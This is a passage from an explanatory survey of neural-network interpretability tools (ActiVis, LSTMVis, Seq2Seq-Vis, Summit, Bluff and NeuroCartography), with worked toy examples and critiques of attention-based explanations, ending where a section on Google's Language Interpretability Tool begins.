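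Susan's next step is to train more models, for example with filters that cover longer phrases. This is sensible because a filter has to span four words to cover "What is the diameter" at once. Li and Roth had helped their own classifier differently, with lists of words related to each type of answer, such as "away" for distances. The scenario ends before Susan has results from the new models.

### Fitting ActiVis into Facebook's platform

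Facebook's engineers already trained their models on FBLearner Flow, so Kahng and colleagues built ActiVis into it. In May 2016, Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow* reported that more than 25% of the company's engineering team used the platform and that over a million models had been trained on it. Writing special code for each kind of model would have been impractical.

To use ActiVis, the developer of a model adds three function calls, named preprocess, process and postprocess, to the existing code so that the training run saves the data ActiVis needs. When training ends, a link to ActiVis appears in FBLearner Flow, and colleagues who reuse the model don't have to write any code. Developers can also supply their own functions to define subsets, which is useful for photos and sound. For example, an object recognition program could pick out all the images that contain a dog.

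Computing and storing activations for every array in a large network would take too much time and space. Developers therefore list the few arrays that users are likely to want, such as the last hidden layer, and users can request others through the platform. This relies on someone guessing in advance where a problem might be.

The instance panel has a similar drawback because it shows only a sample of about 1,000 instances, including any test cases that users request, while the averages in the matrix can cover the whole dataset. If an error affects one instance in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. Engineers can add difficult examples they already know about, but the sample is unlikely to reveal a rare failure that nobody has thought of.

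The published version of ActiVis handled only classification models. It also could not display layers whose number of neurons changes with input length, which Kahng and colleagues left for future work.

### Three employees and their own models

Three Facebook employees, whom Kahng and colleagues call Bob, Dave and Carol, tested ActiVis in 60-minute sessions. All three worked with text, and they explored their own models while thinking aloud.

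Bob, a software engineer, was comparing models that detect what a person wants from a short message, such as transport for "I need a ride". He first learned from the graph how his model used padding, the filler added to inputs. He then looked at the output of the convolution. Some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter did not. This gave him an idea of which words might be most useful for classification.

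Dave worked on the same kind of problem but focused more on preparing training data. Like Bob, he had his own test cases, and both liked being able to compare the activations of these familiar examples with those of other messages.

Carol, a data scientist with a doctorate in natural language processing, noticed that some texts with very different content had unexpectedly similar activations and that some neurons did not activate at all. She suspected that different training settings would improve the model, so she decided to change them.

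Both of Carol's observations could occur in a model that works correctly. A good detector of transport requests should respond similarly to "I need a ride" and "Let's take a cab", even though the only word they share is "a". A neuron that is inactive for a few selected texts may be active for others, which she could check by looking at the class averages.

Kahng and colleagues report what the three noticed and planned to do, but give no accuracy figures from before or after. They describe improved models only in a scenario, which they based on discussions with Facebook researchers and engineers. In it, a character named Alice sees that many neurons in her ranking model have activations close to zero. She trains new versions with different settings, such as fewer neurons, and finds that some perform better. The scenario includes no figures for the improvement.

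## Searching hidden states and changing outputs: LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

ActiVis works with one row of activations per example, but a recurrent network produces a new row after every word, and averaging those rows would lose the word order. LSTMVis keeps the order and, when a user marks a phrase, searches the corpus for other phrases that activate the same hidden states. Two years later, *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) let users both inspect and change the output of translation models.

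### Selecting states and ranking matches

An LSTM has two vectors at each word, the hidden state and a "cell state" that serves as its longer-term memory. LSTMVis can display either, and Strobelt and colleagues found the cell states easier to work with.

The user sets a threshold $\ell$. A hidden state, here a single number within either vector, is "on" at a word if its value there is at least $\ell$, and "off" otherwise. If $h_{t,c}$ is the value of state $c$ at word $t$, marking the words from $a$ to $b$ selects the set

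$$S_1 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

The user can also require the states to be off at the word just before the phrase, just after it, or both. This removes states that cover the phrase only because they are on for a longer stretch of text.

Suppose the whole corpus is one sentence of five words, the network has three hidden states, and the threshold is 0.5:

| State | A | dog | chased | the | cat |
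|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Marking "A dog" selects states 1 and 2 but not state 3, which is off at "A". If the user also requires the states to be off at the next word, "chased", only state 1 remains, because state 2 is still on there.

To find matches for the original selection, LSTMVis computes the set $S_2$ of states that are on throughout each candidate span. It ranks the spans by the number of states they share with the selection, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. If two spans tie, the one with the smaller combined set $|S_1 \cup S_2|$ comes first, which penalizes extra states. Length breaks any remaining ties, with longer spans first. The best spans outside the selection are:

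| Span | States on throughout | Shared states | Size of combined set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 (tied) |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 (tied) |
| chased | 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without the tie-breaks, the list could fill up with single words, because a short span meets the condition more easily than a longer span that contains it. Any state that is on throughout "the cat" is also on at "cat", so the shorter span shares at least as many states with the selection.

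The result can depend heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.65, marking "A dog" selects only state 1, and "the cat" no longer matches because state 1 is only 0.6 at "the". A user who finds a pattern should check that it survives small changes to the threshold. The rule also treats strongly negative values like zero. Hidden states in an LSTM range from −1 to 1, so a state that marks a phrase by dropping to −0.9 will never appear in a selection.

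LSTMVis scores only spans where a minimum number of the selected states are on, because real corpora are too large to score every span. It displays the 50 best matches, one per row, next to a heatmap of how many selected states are on at each word.

### Brackets, phrases and chords

LSTMVis finds the matches, but the user has to work out what they have in common. Annotations can help. If someone has labelled the corpus with parts of speech, LSTMVis can colour each matched word by its label. The user may then see that fifty phrases with no words in common share the same sequence of labels, such as determiner, adjective, noun. Because the labels come from outside the network, the user can also test guesses against them.

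Strobelt and colleagues first tried the system on an artificial language whose structure they knew. Its strings consist of brackets, nested up to four levels deep, and digits that give the current level, as in "(1(2)1)". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 hidden states to predict the next character. Most of the hidden states changed at brackets. When they selected "(4", several states stayed active, and the matches were stretches of varying length at the fourth level of nesting.

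This is a good check that LSTMVis can find a pattern that ought to exist, since the network must keep track of depth somehow to predict the digits. It doesn't show that the network uses these particular states to do so. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on bracket sequences also encoded the nesting depth, but removing this information from their activations did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Accuracy collapsed only when the experimenters blocked attention to the most recent bracket still open. The equivalent test for the LSTM would be to hold the selected states at zero and count the wrong digits. LSTMVis can't do this because it reads hidden states from a file and has no connection to the running network. This separation also lets it work with any software for training networks.

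To test the tool on real language, the team trained a network to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Selecting "a very marked improvement" produced a list of only noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting a range that began with "has invited" produced verb phrases. The network had not been given any information about phrases, so the team suspected that it had learned the distinction on its own.

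Strobelt and colleagues say that LSTMVis can't confirm a hypothesis like this. One reason is that the match list only shows what the text looks like when the selected states are on. If the same states were off for half of all noun phrases, the list would omit those phrases. The team therefore ran a separate check on every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the corpus. They recorded which states were on throughout each phrase and plotted the results using PCA. The noun phrases separated from the verb phrases.

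This is stronger evidence than a list of 50 matches, but it has another possible explanation. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, and "the" may change the hidden states differently from "has" even if the network doesn't represent phrases. A harder test would compare the hidden states at words like "plans" when they are used as nouns and when they are used as verbs.

The clearest patterns came from music. Strobelt and colleagues trained a network on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and found single hidden states that turned on at the start of a common progression and off when it resolved. One state followed variants of I–V–vi–IV, one of the most familiar sequences in pop. In text and biological data, single states rarely had such a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. The published chord examples are a selection, and the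 researchers don't count how often each state turned on elsewhere or failed to turn on during its progression.

None of these examples led to a better network. The genomics researcher who contacted the team came closer to ordinary debugging. He noticed that one layer of his network used very few of its available states and that a badly aligned convolutional layer had left artefacts in another layer. He could see both by viewing the raw values beside the predictions, without searching for matches, and he used these observations when planning his next experiments.

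### The five stages of a translation

Seq2Seq-Vis is connected to a live model, so users can change something and see a new translation. It works with sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. Strobelt and colleagues divide the process into five stages and give each a display:

| Stage | What the model does | What the user sees |
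|---|---|---|
| Encode | Computes a vector for each source word that also reflects the words around it | Training sentences with similar encoder vectors |
| Decode | Computes a vector for the translation so far | Training sentences with similar decoder vectors |
| Attend | Weights the source words by their relevance to the next step | Lines between source and target words, thicker for larger weights |
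| Predict | Gives every word in the target vocabulary a probability of coming next | The most likely words, with bars for their probabilities |
| Search | Extends several partial translations and keeps the best | A tree of the partial translations |

The attention weights come from comparing the current decoder vector $y'_t$ with each encoder vector $x'_s$. The model takes their dot product, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions, and applies the softmax function:

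$$a_{s,t} = \frac{\exp(x'_s \cdot y'_t)}{\sum_r \exp(x'_r \cdot y'_t)}$$

It then averages the encoder vectors using these weights and combines the result with the decoder vector to predict the next word.

Readers can't interpret the encoder and decoder vectors directly, so Seq2Seq-Vis explains them through examples. It stores the vectors for 50,000 training sentences in advance. For any vector in the current translation, it finds the 20 closest stored vectors and displays their sentences with the relevant word highlighted. It also draws a projection of the vectors. Because the search uses the original vectors, users can use it to check a suspicious cluster in the projection.

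### How "dunkel" went missing

The main example in *Seq2Seq-Vis* follows an unnamed analyst who is building a German-to-English model from a small collection of translated talks. The model has to translate "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets". Its translation leaves out "dunkel" ("dark") and ends with "when it gets to the streets".

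The analyst checks the stages in turn, starting with the encoder vector for "dunkel". Most of its 20 neighbours come from sentences that use the same word or a variant of it. A few, such as "db", look like faults in the training data. She concludes that the encoder has processed the word correctly.

Next she looks at the decoder vectors at "gets" and "streets", which lie close together on the projection and share neighbours. Because a decoder vector prepares the next word, she moves the highlighting in the neighbouring sentences one word to the right. The highlighted words now include "dark", "darker" and "darkness", so the decoder also seems ready to produce the missing word after "gets".

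A thick line in the attention display connects this position to "dunkel", so she rules out attention as well. In the list of predictions, "to" has a slightly higher probability than "dark". She doesn't count this as the main fault, because the search stage should be able to recover from a near tie. Finally, she opens the search tree, finds that none of the partial translations contains "dark", and concludes that the search was too narrow.

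To try a repair, she clicks on "dark" in the list of predictions. Seq2Seq-Vis keeps the translation up to and including that word unchanged, and the model then completes the sentence correctly.

### Beam search with a narrow beam

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. A model can't score every possible sentence, so it uses beam search. At each step, it extends every partial translation it has kept with every possible next word, then keeps the $K$ most probable extensions, where $K$ is the width of the beam.

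Here are some invented probabilities for the two words that follow "when it gets":

| First word | Probability | Best second word | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.40 | the | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| dark | 0.38 | in | 0.90 | 0.342 |

With a width of 1, the search keeps "to" at the first step and discards "dark", so at the second step it can only reach "to the", with a product of 0.20. With a width of 2, it keeps both words, and "dark in" has the highest product at the second step, 0.342.

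A wider beam can also lose a word that is almost as likely as the most likely one, because the search keeps only $K$ partial translations in total. Suppose the search has a width of 2 and has kept "when it gets", with a product of 0.50, and "when it comes", with 0.40. If "to" has a probability of 0.60 after "comes", the three best extensions are "comes to" at 0.24, "gets to" at 0.20 and "gets dark" at 0.19. The search discards "gets dark", even though "dark" was only slightly less likely than "to" after "when it gets".

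### What the forced choice proves

The click on "dark" is the only step that intervenes in the translation. In the earlier steps, the analyst reads values from a single run and judges whether they look normal. The neighbours of "dunkel", for instance, suggest that the encoder vector contains the word's meaning, but they don't show that the later stages use it. The bracket transformers similarly encoded depth without needing it.

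The forced choice shows that the model can finish the sentence correctly once it has the right word, but it doesn't prove that the search was at fault. Suppose "in" had a probability of only 0.40 after "dark" in the table above. The product for "dark in" would then be 0.152, below the 0.20 for "to the". A wider beam would still return the wrong translation, because the model would assign it a higher probability, but forcing "dark" would still produce the correct sentence.

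To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs to compare the total scores of the two complete translations. The search missed the correct translation if it scores higher, and the model needs fixing if it scores lower. Strobelt and colleagues say that choosing "dark" leads to a more likely sentence overall, but they give no totals. They also say that a larger $K$ would "probably" have included "dark" in the search, but don't report rerunning the search with one.

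The analyst's method also assumes that only one stage is at fault. But the German sentence offers no support for "gets to the streets", so a near tie between "to" and "dark" is already a poor prediction. One engineer might widen the beam and another might look for more training data, and both remedies would be consistent with what the displays show.

Forced choices are useful for exploring a model even when there is no error to explain. In a summarization example, a user clicks on alternative words and gets summaries of five to thirteen words. Changing "for" to "on" makes the model insert an extra phrase, which keeps the sentence grammatical. In another example, a poorly trained translation model repeats "in Stuttgart", and the display shows its decoder vectors returning to almost the same place. Forcing a different word ends the repetition but doesn't fix the fault that caused it.

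Users can also change the input. In one example, a model rewrites dates in a standard format, and a user compares "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000". When the model produces the month, it attends to "r" and "c" in "March" and to "y" in "May", the letters that distinguish the two words. After it has read only "Ma", the encoder vector's neighbours are split almost equally between the two months. Comparing these inputs is more convincing than examining one alone, because they differ only in the month.

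### Can attention explain an output?

The thick line to "dunkel" was the analyst's only evidence that attention had worked. Seq2Seq-Vis also lets users overwrite the attention weights, and the paper demonstrates this on dates, but the analyst doesn't use that feature here. Within a year, researchers in language processing were arguing over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

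Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a standard importance measure was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately.

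Jain and Wallace also looked for alternative attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the network gave a large weight to the word "waste". They moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the network's output stayed at 0.01. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would suggest contradictory reasons for the same prediction.

Their explanation for the weak correlation applies to any display that draws lines to words. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position contains information from other words, so a large weight on the position of "waste" is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself. The same is true of the line that ends at "dunkel". The neighbour search partly eases this concern, because most of the closest training vectors also belonged to uses of "dunkel", which suggests that the vector still mainly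 represents that word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the new weights. A classifier with two possible answers also reduces a long text to a single number, so many sets of weights would be expected to lead to the same one. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the network, its score on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

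They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. The networks succeeded, though their weights could not differ as much as in the earlier experiments. To compare how informative the two sets of weights were, they used each to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights, so the original weights had captured information about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, however, the imitators' weights worked just as well as the originals.

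Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's decision depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. A plausible explanation gives a sensible account of the decision, while a faithful one describes how the network actually reached it. Attention can provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. Someone debugging a model needs a faithful explanation, since a merely plausible one can lead them to repair the wrong stage.

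Neither paper tested translation, where attention matters much more. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) replaced the learned attention weights in trained networks with equal ones. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.7% to about 84%, while a translation score fell from 31.3 to about 2. They attribute the difference to what the weights depend on. In a text classifier, the weights depend only on the text and act as a simple filter. In translation, they also depend on the translation so far, so they have to select different source words at each step.

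In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) provide the closest evidence for the "dunkel" case. They used the same collection of talks and the same translation software, OpenNMT. For each word of a translation, they changed the attention in three ways and checked whether the model still chose that word. At least one of the changes left the choice intact for 68% of function words, such as "to" and "the", but for only 21% of content words, such as "dark". These figures are lower bounds, since other changes might have left the choice intact for more words.

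Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions, but in their results attention plays a substantial role in producing content words. When they removed only the source word with the largest weight, only 15% of content words stayed the same, compared with 52% of function words. If "dunkel" had lost its weight, "dark" would probably have become less likely. But the model produced "to", a function word, and might well have done so without any attention to "dunkel".

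The thick line also can't show why the model chose between "to" and "dark" as it did. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the model computes its attention before it chooses the next word, so the weights after "gets" are exactly the same for both words. The analyst can use the line to argue that the model had access to "dunkel", but the reason for the mistake has to lie elsewhere.

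### What carried over to transformers

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language processing. LSTMVis can in principle display a transformer's states, because it needs only a vector for each word. But its selection rule looks for states that stay active, which suits a network that has to carry information forward. While a recurrent network reads text inside brackets, it must keep some record from one word to the next that the bracket is open. A transformer can retrieve the opening bracket through attention when it needs it, so no state has to stay active in between.

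The neighbour search does not depend on recurrence, and Strobelt and colleagues designed Seq2Seq-Vis to work with transformer encoders as well. Forcing a word works with any model that produces text one word at a time, including today's large language models.

Attention displays also remained in use, and researchers continued to argue about them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that translation transformers often attend to uninformative source words, so the lines connect words that don't correspond. This attention controls how much the models rely on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore still consider attention a good way to interpret these models, but a user who reads the lines as word-for-word translations will misunderstand them. *LLMs Explain't*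 (2026) criticizes visual analysis tools for encouraging this kind of reading by presenting attention patterns as grammatical or semantic links.

Researchers now trust changing a model's internals more than looking at them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this shift partly to the doubts that Jain and Wallace raised. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes attention's value as evidence as still contested. It tests that value in language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters by shifting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

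*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes two common interventions. Ablation sets an internal value to zero or an average, while patching replaces it with the value from a different input. For "dunkel", an analyst could patch in the encoder vector from a sentence about streets that get bright and see whether "dark" becomes less likely. The survey calls these methods the "gold standard" for locating the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, but notes that they need a lot of computation. Displays like those in Seq2Seq-Vis can still help an analyst choose which parts to test.

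## Summarizing a whole class as a graph: Summit

Users of LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis start from one phrase or one sentence. This works well for tracing a particular error, but they learn little about how a network handles a whole category of inputs. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has about 1,200 images in each of its 1,000 classes. An engineer who wants to know which features a network uses to recognize wolves could study a heatmap of every wolf photo and try to remember what they have in common. She could also examine neurons one at a time, but she wouldn't know which of them matter for wolves or how they work together.

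Summit condenses each class into one graph. The nodes are channels that respond strongly to images of the class, and the edges are the connections through which earlier channels most strongly activate later ones. Hohman and colleagues call this an attribution graph. Anthropic used the same name in 2025 for graphs of language models, which are made by a different method. Hohman and colleagues built Summit for InceptionV1, a convolutional network whose top five predictions include the correct class for 89.5% of ImageNet images. The graphs cover the network's nine main layers, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output.

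### Counting the most active channels

A channel gives an activation for every position in an image. Summit keeps only the largest of these, $z_{ij}$ for image $i$ and channel $j$, because an average over the whole image would dilute a feature that appears in one corner. It then divides by the total for the layer:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{ik}}$$

For each image, Summit records the channels from the strongest down until their shares of the activation add up to 3%. It therefore records fewer channels for an image that activates a few of them very strongly. The count $A_{cj}$ is the number of images of class $c$ for which Summit recorded channel $j$. Hohman and colleagues also considered recording a fixed number of channels per image, but this would add weak channels for some images and leave out strong ones for others. Their formula leaves out the channel that takes the total past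 3%, while their written description includes it.

This example shows the whole procedure using three invented photos of a fish and a network with four channels. The early layer has channels for scales and fingers, and the later layer has channels for a fish and a held fish. To keep the arithmetic simple, each channel has one value per photo, with Fish = 2 × Scales + Fingers and Held fish = Scales + 2 × Fingers. The cut-off is 60% because 3% would make no sense with so few channels.

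| Photo | Scales | Fingers | Fish | Held fish | Channels recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 10 | Scales, Fish, Held fish |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 13 | Fingers, Fish, Held fish |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 | Fingers, Held fish |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |

In photo 1, Scales has 75% of the early layer's activation, which is enough to pass the cut-off by itself. Fish has only 58% of the later layer's activation, which is below the cut-off, so Summit would also record Held fish.

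### Counting influences between layers

The counts don't show how the channels are connected. In a convolutional layer, each output channel $Y_j$ is a sum with one term for every input channel $X_i$, before the network applies the activation function:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

Here $K_i^{(j)}$ is the small set of weights that links input channel $i$ to output channel $j$, and $*$ stands for convolution, the operation of sliding those weights across the image. Each term in the sum is a map of what one earlier channel contributed. Summit takes the largest value in that map as the influence of channel $i$ on channel $j$:

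$$L_{ij} = \max\left(X_i * K_i^{(j)}\right)$$

For each image, Summit records the five earlier channels that most influence each later channel. The weight of an edge is the number of images in the class for which the earlier channel was among these five. InceptionV1's layers contain parallel branches, so some connections between main layers take two steps, and Summit scores these by the weaker step.

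In the toy network, convolution is just multiplication by a weight, and recording one influence instead of five is enough:

| Photo | Strongest influence on Fish | Strongest influence on Held fish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scales (12 against 2) | Scales (6 against 4) |
| 2 | Scales (6 against 5) | Fingers (10 against 3) |
| 3 | Fingers (5 against 2) | Fingers (10 against 1) |

The edge from Scales to Fish therefore has weight 2 and the edge from Scales to Held fish has weight 1. The edges from Fingers to Fish and Held fish have weights 1 and 2, respectively.

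### Extracting the graph with PageRank

The full graph of InceptionV1 has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges, far too many to draw. Summit reduces it with Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. The algorithm scores each channel by the share of time a walker moving through the graph would spend there. The walker usually follows an edge, choosing heavier edges more often, and sometimes jumps to a random channel. In the personalized version, the jumps favor certain channels, which in Summit are those with high activation counts.

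The scores satisfy

$$x_v = \alpha \sum_u x_u \frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_k w_{uk}} + J\,p_v$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, $\alpha$ is the probability of following an edge where there is one, $p_v$ is the probability that a jump lands on $v$, and $J$ is the overall share of steps that are jumps. To get $p_v$, Summit divides each activation count by the largest count in its layer, and the program then rescales the results to add up to 1.

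Hohman and colleagues ran 100 iterations with the NetworkX software library but don't give a value for $\alpha$. The default in Hagberg and Liu's *Source code for networkx.algorithms.link_analysis.pagerank_alg* is 0.85. With that value, and with edges that run from the early layer to the later one, the toy network gives these scores:

| Channel | Count ÷ largest in layer | Jump probability | Final score |
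|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Fingers | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Fish | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Held fish | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Finally, Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer until together they make up 7.5% of the layer's total score. In the toy example, a cut-off of 60% keeps only Fingers in the early layer but both channels in the later layer. Scales is therefore left out of the graph, although it influenced Fish most in two of the three photos.

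PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class. Hohman and colleagues generated the data for all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors. They report that the choice of cut-offs made little difference when there were many images, but give no figures.

### The map, the sidebar and the graph

Anyone can open the finished graphs in a web browser. A map on the left shows each class as a dot, which Summit places by applying UMAP to the activation counts. The user can switch between layers and watch the dots move. Below the map, a sidebar lists the classes in order of similarity to the selected one, with each class's accuracy and a small histogram of the probabilities the network gave its images. Sorting by accuracy puts the least accurate classes at the top. Summit calculates the similarities from the counts themselves, so they are more reliable than distances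 on the map.

The selected class's graph fills the rest of the screen, with the last layer at the top. Each node represents a channel and shows its feature visualization, a synthetic image that an algorithm has adjusted to activate that channel as strongly as possible. The images are larger for channels with higher activation counts, and the edges are thicker where influence counts are higher. Users can hide less important channels with a slider.

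Synthetic images can be hard to read, so pointing at one brings up ten patches from real photos that strongly activate the same channel. A user who sees ten patches of fingers will probably call it a finger channel. However, the patches come from the whole dataset, not just from the selected class. Some channels respond to several unrelated things, so the patches may not show what activated the channel in this class.

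### Hands holding fish

Hohman and colleagues carried out all the published explorations of InceptionV1 with Summit themselves. The best known concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish that the network classifies accurately. They started from the first layer of the tench graph and at first found channels for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d, a middle layer. These responded only to the fish's body, and the graph had no channels for its eyes, face or fins. Another channel's example patches showed fingers holding a fish, and the researchers traced its inputs to channels for scales, people and fish.

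Most of the training photos show a person holding the fish, so for comparison they opened the graph for the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from picking it up, and found no channels for people. This rules out one explanation, that the hand channels respond to everything and would appear in any fish's graph.

The graph for the lionfish class contained surprisingly few fish parts and many textures, such as stripes and quills, until a channel for an orange fish in water appeared near the output.

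Brendel and Bethge found the same clue in a different network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). Their BagNets score small patches of an image separately and average the scores, so each patch's contribution to the answer can be calculated exactly. For tench, the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, and the photos typically showed the fish held up like a trophy. BagNets using patches of 33 by 33 pixels were almost as accurate as InceptionV1, and ranked the right class in their top five for 87.6% of images.

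This makes it very plausible that InceptionV1 also uses the hands. Brendel and Bethge found that covering the patches most important to a BagNet also lowered the confidence of four standard networks, but InceptionV1 was not one of them.

Other explorations are more open to interpretation. In the early layers, the class "horsecart" is most similar to machines such as harvesters and snowplows. In the middle layers it moves closer to bison and oxen, and by the last layer it is again closest to machines. Hohman and colleagues also compared the graphs for black bears and brown bears. The two graphs share many channels up to the middle of the network, then split into separate channels for black or brown fur and faces. They conclude that InceptionV1 appears to tell the bears apart by colour. Recolouring some bear photos would have tested this directly, but they don't report trying it.

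### What the counts leave out

The main weakness of Summit's method is that it never uses the network's output. It selects images by their correct class, including any the network misclassified, and counts activations and influences in the hidden layers without measuring how much each channel raised the score for "tench".

Suppose the toy network's score for "tench" is the value of Fish. Held fish then has no effect on that score, yet it has the highest PageRank and would be the largest image in the graph. Scales isn't in the graph, but setting it to zero would reduce Fish in photo 1 from 14 to 2.

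Hohman and colleagues found channels with high counts that they considered meaningless. One channel in mixed3a responded to the frame of the image whatever the photo showed, and four others in the first two layers were similar. They checked this by hand for more than 100 classes and by computer for all of them, then excluded the five channels and regenerated every graph. InceptionV1 itself still contained the channels, so whether the network needs them remains unknown. Strong activation therefore may not prove that a channel matters, even if the channel responds to something recognizable, such as a hand.

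Taking the maximum also hides evidence against a class. If every weight between two channels is negative, the earlier channel can only suppress the later one. Its influence is never above zero, so it will almost never be among the top five. For example, a network might separate black bears from brown bears partly by using black fur as evidence against "brown bear", and the graph would have no edge for this.

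Like the averages in ActiVis, the counts mix different kinds of images. If half the photos of a class show a fish in someone's hands and half show one in a pond, a user could easily conclude from the graph that the network recognizes the class by the combination of hands and water.

The obvious test would be to set the "hands holding fish" channel to zero and count how many tench photos InceptionV1 still classifies correctly. Hohman and colleagues don't report doing this. They also don't report testing the network on photos of tench without people, or of people holding something else.

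*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) describes this second kind of test for other classes. Four ImageNet models labelled photos of bird feeders "hummingbird" and photos of eucalyptus "koala", though neither animal was in the photos. Tench is one of the 100 classes in the paper's dataset for measuring how far a classifier relies on such misleading features. So it seems likely that some ImageNet models rely on something other than the fish to recognize tench, but this doesn't show whether InceptionV1 depends on the channel in Summit's graph.

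### Bluff and NeuroCartography

Members of the same group at Georgia Tech developed Summit's approach in two directions. Das, Park and colleagues (2020) used it in *Bluff* to study adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker might alter a photo of a panda so that InceptionV1 classifies it as an armadillo. Bluff shows which channels respond to normal panda images, to normal armadillo images, to both, or only to the altered panda images.

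Das and colleagues replaced Summit's counts with medians, because the groups of images differ in size and a larger group would have produced larger counts. They could then subtract the median for normal images from the median for attacked ones to see which channels an attack had excited or inhibited. This comparison is better than Summit's because an attacked image of a panda is almost the same as the original.

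For the panda, the attack excited a channel for brown birds, followed by channels for scales and bumps. An attack that made the model classify diamondback snakes as vine snakes excited channels for blue, although vine snakes are green.

Das and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger attack on the diamondback photos. The weaker attack used 28 channels that were not important for either snake, and the stronger one used 9. For pandas, the numbers were 29 and 8. Das and colleagues conclude that a weak attack relies on many unrelated features. But Bluff includes only successful attacks, and a weak attack may succeed on fewer photos, so the counts for the two attacks may come from different sets of images. A channel also counts as unimportant if it narrowly misses the top ten in its layer for normal photos. They planned to let users delete channels and watch the prediction change, but the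 published version of Bluff couldn't do this.

In *NeuroCartography* (2021), Park, Das and colleagues addressed another limitation of Summit, which treats every channel separately even when several detect the same thing. NeuroCartography groups two channels in the same layer if they respond to many of the same images and are active in the same parts of them. For example, it would separate a channel for cars from one for roads, because cars and roads often appear in the same photo but in different places.

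Park and colleagues tested these groups on 244 online workers. The workers saw example patches from six channels and marked those that belonged together. In the sets made from a group, five channels came from the group and the sixth was random. People wrongly included the random channel 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for groups the researchers had picked by hand. When all six channels were random, the error rate was 30.6%, so people readily see patterns in unrelated patches, and anyone who names Summit's channels by looking at them could make the same mistake. The experiment shows that the groups make sense to people, but it doesn't test how the network uses them.

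NeuroCartography does let users intervene in the network. When a user clicks on a group, the program sets all its activations to 1, without an input image, and calculates the effect on later layers. Activating a group for dog faces triggered later channels for furry dog faces and for bear faces. This shows what the group can activate, but no real photo would activate one group everywhere and nothing else in its layer. The groups could also make a removal test more informative. If two channels both detect dogs' noses, removing only one may change nothing, so an experimenter would have to remove both. Park and colleagues suggested measuring accuracy while removing neurons, but left it for future work.

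## One interface for many language models: the Language Interpretability Tool

Hohman and colleagues computed Summit's graphs for a single network, and each display in Seq2Seq-Vis corresponds to one stage of a translation model. An engineer who moves from translation to classification would have to find or build another system. Google built the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) to avoid this. It accepts any model that a developer can run from Python and shows only the panels that suit that model.

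### The What-If Tool

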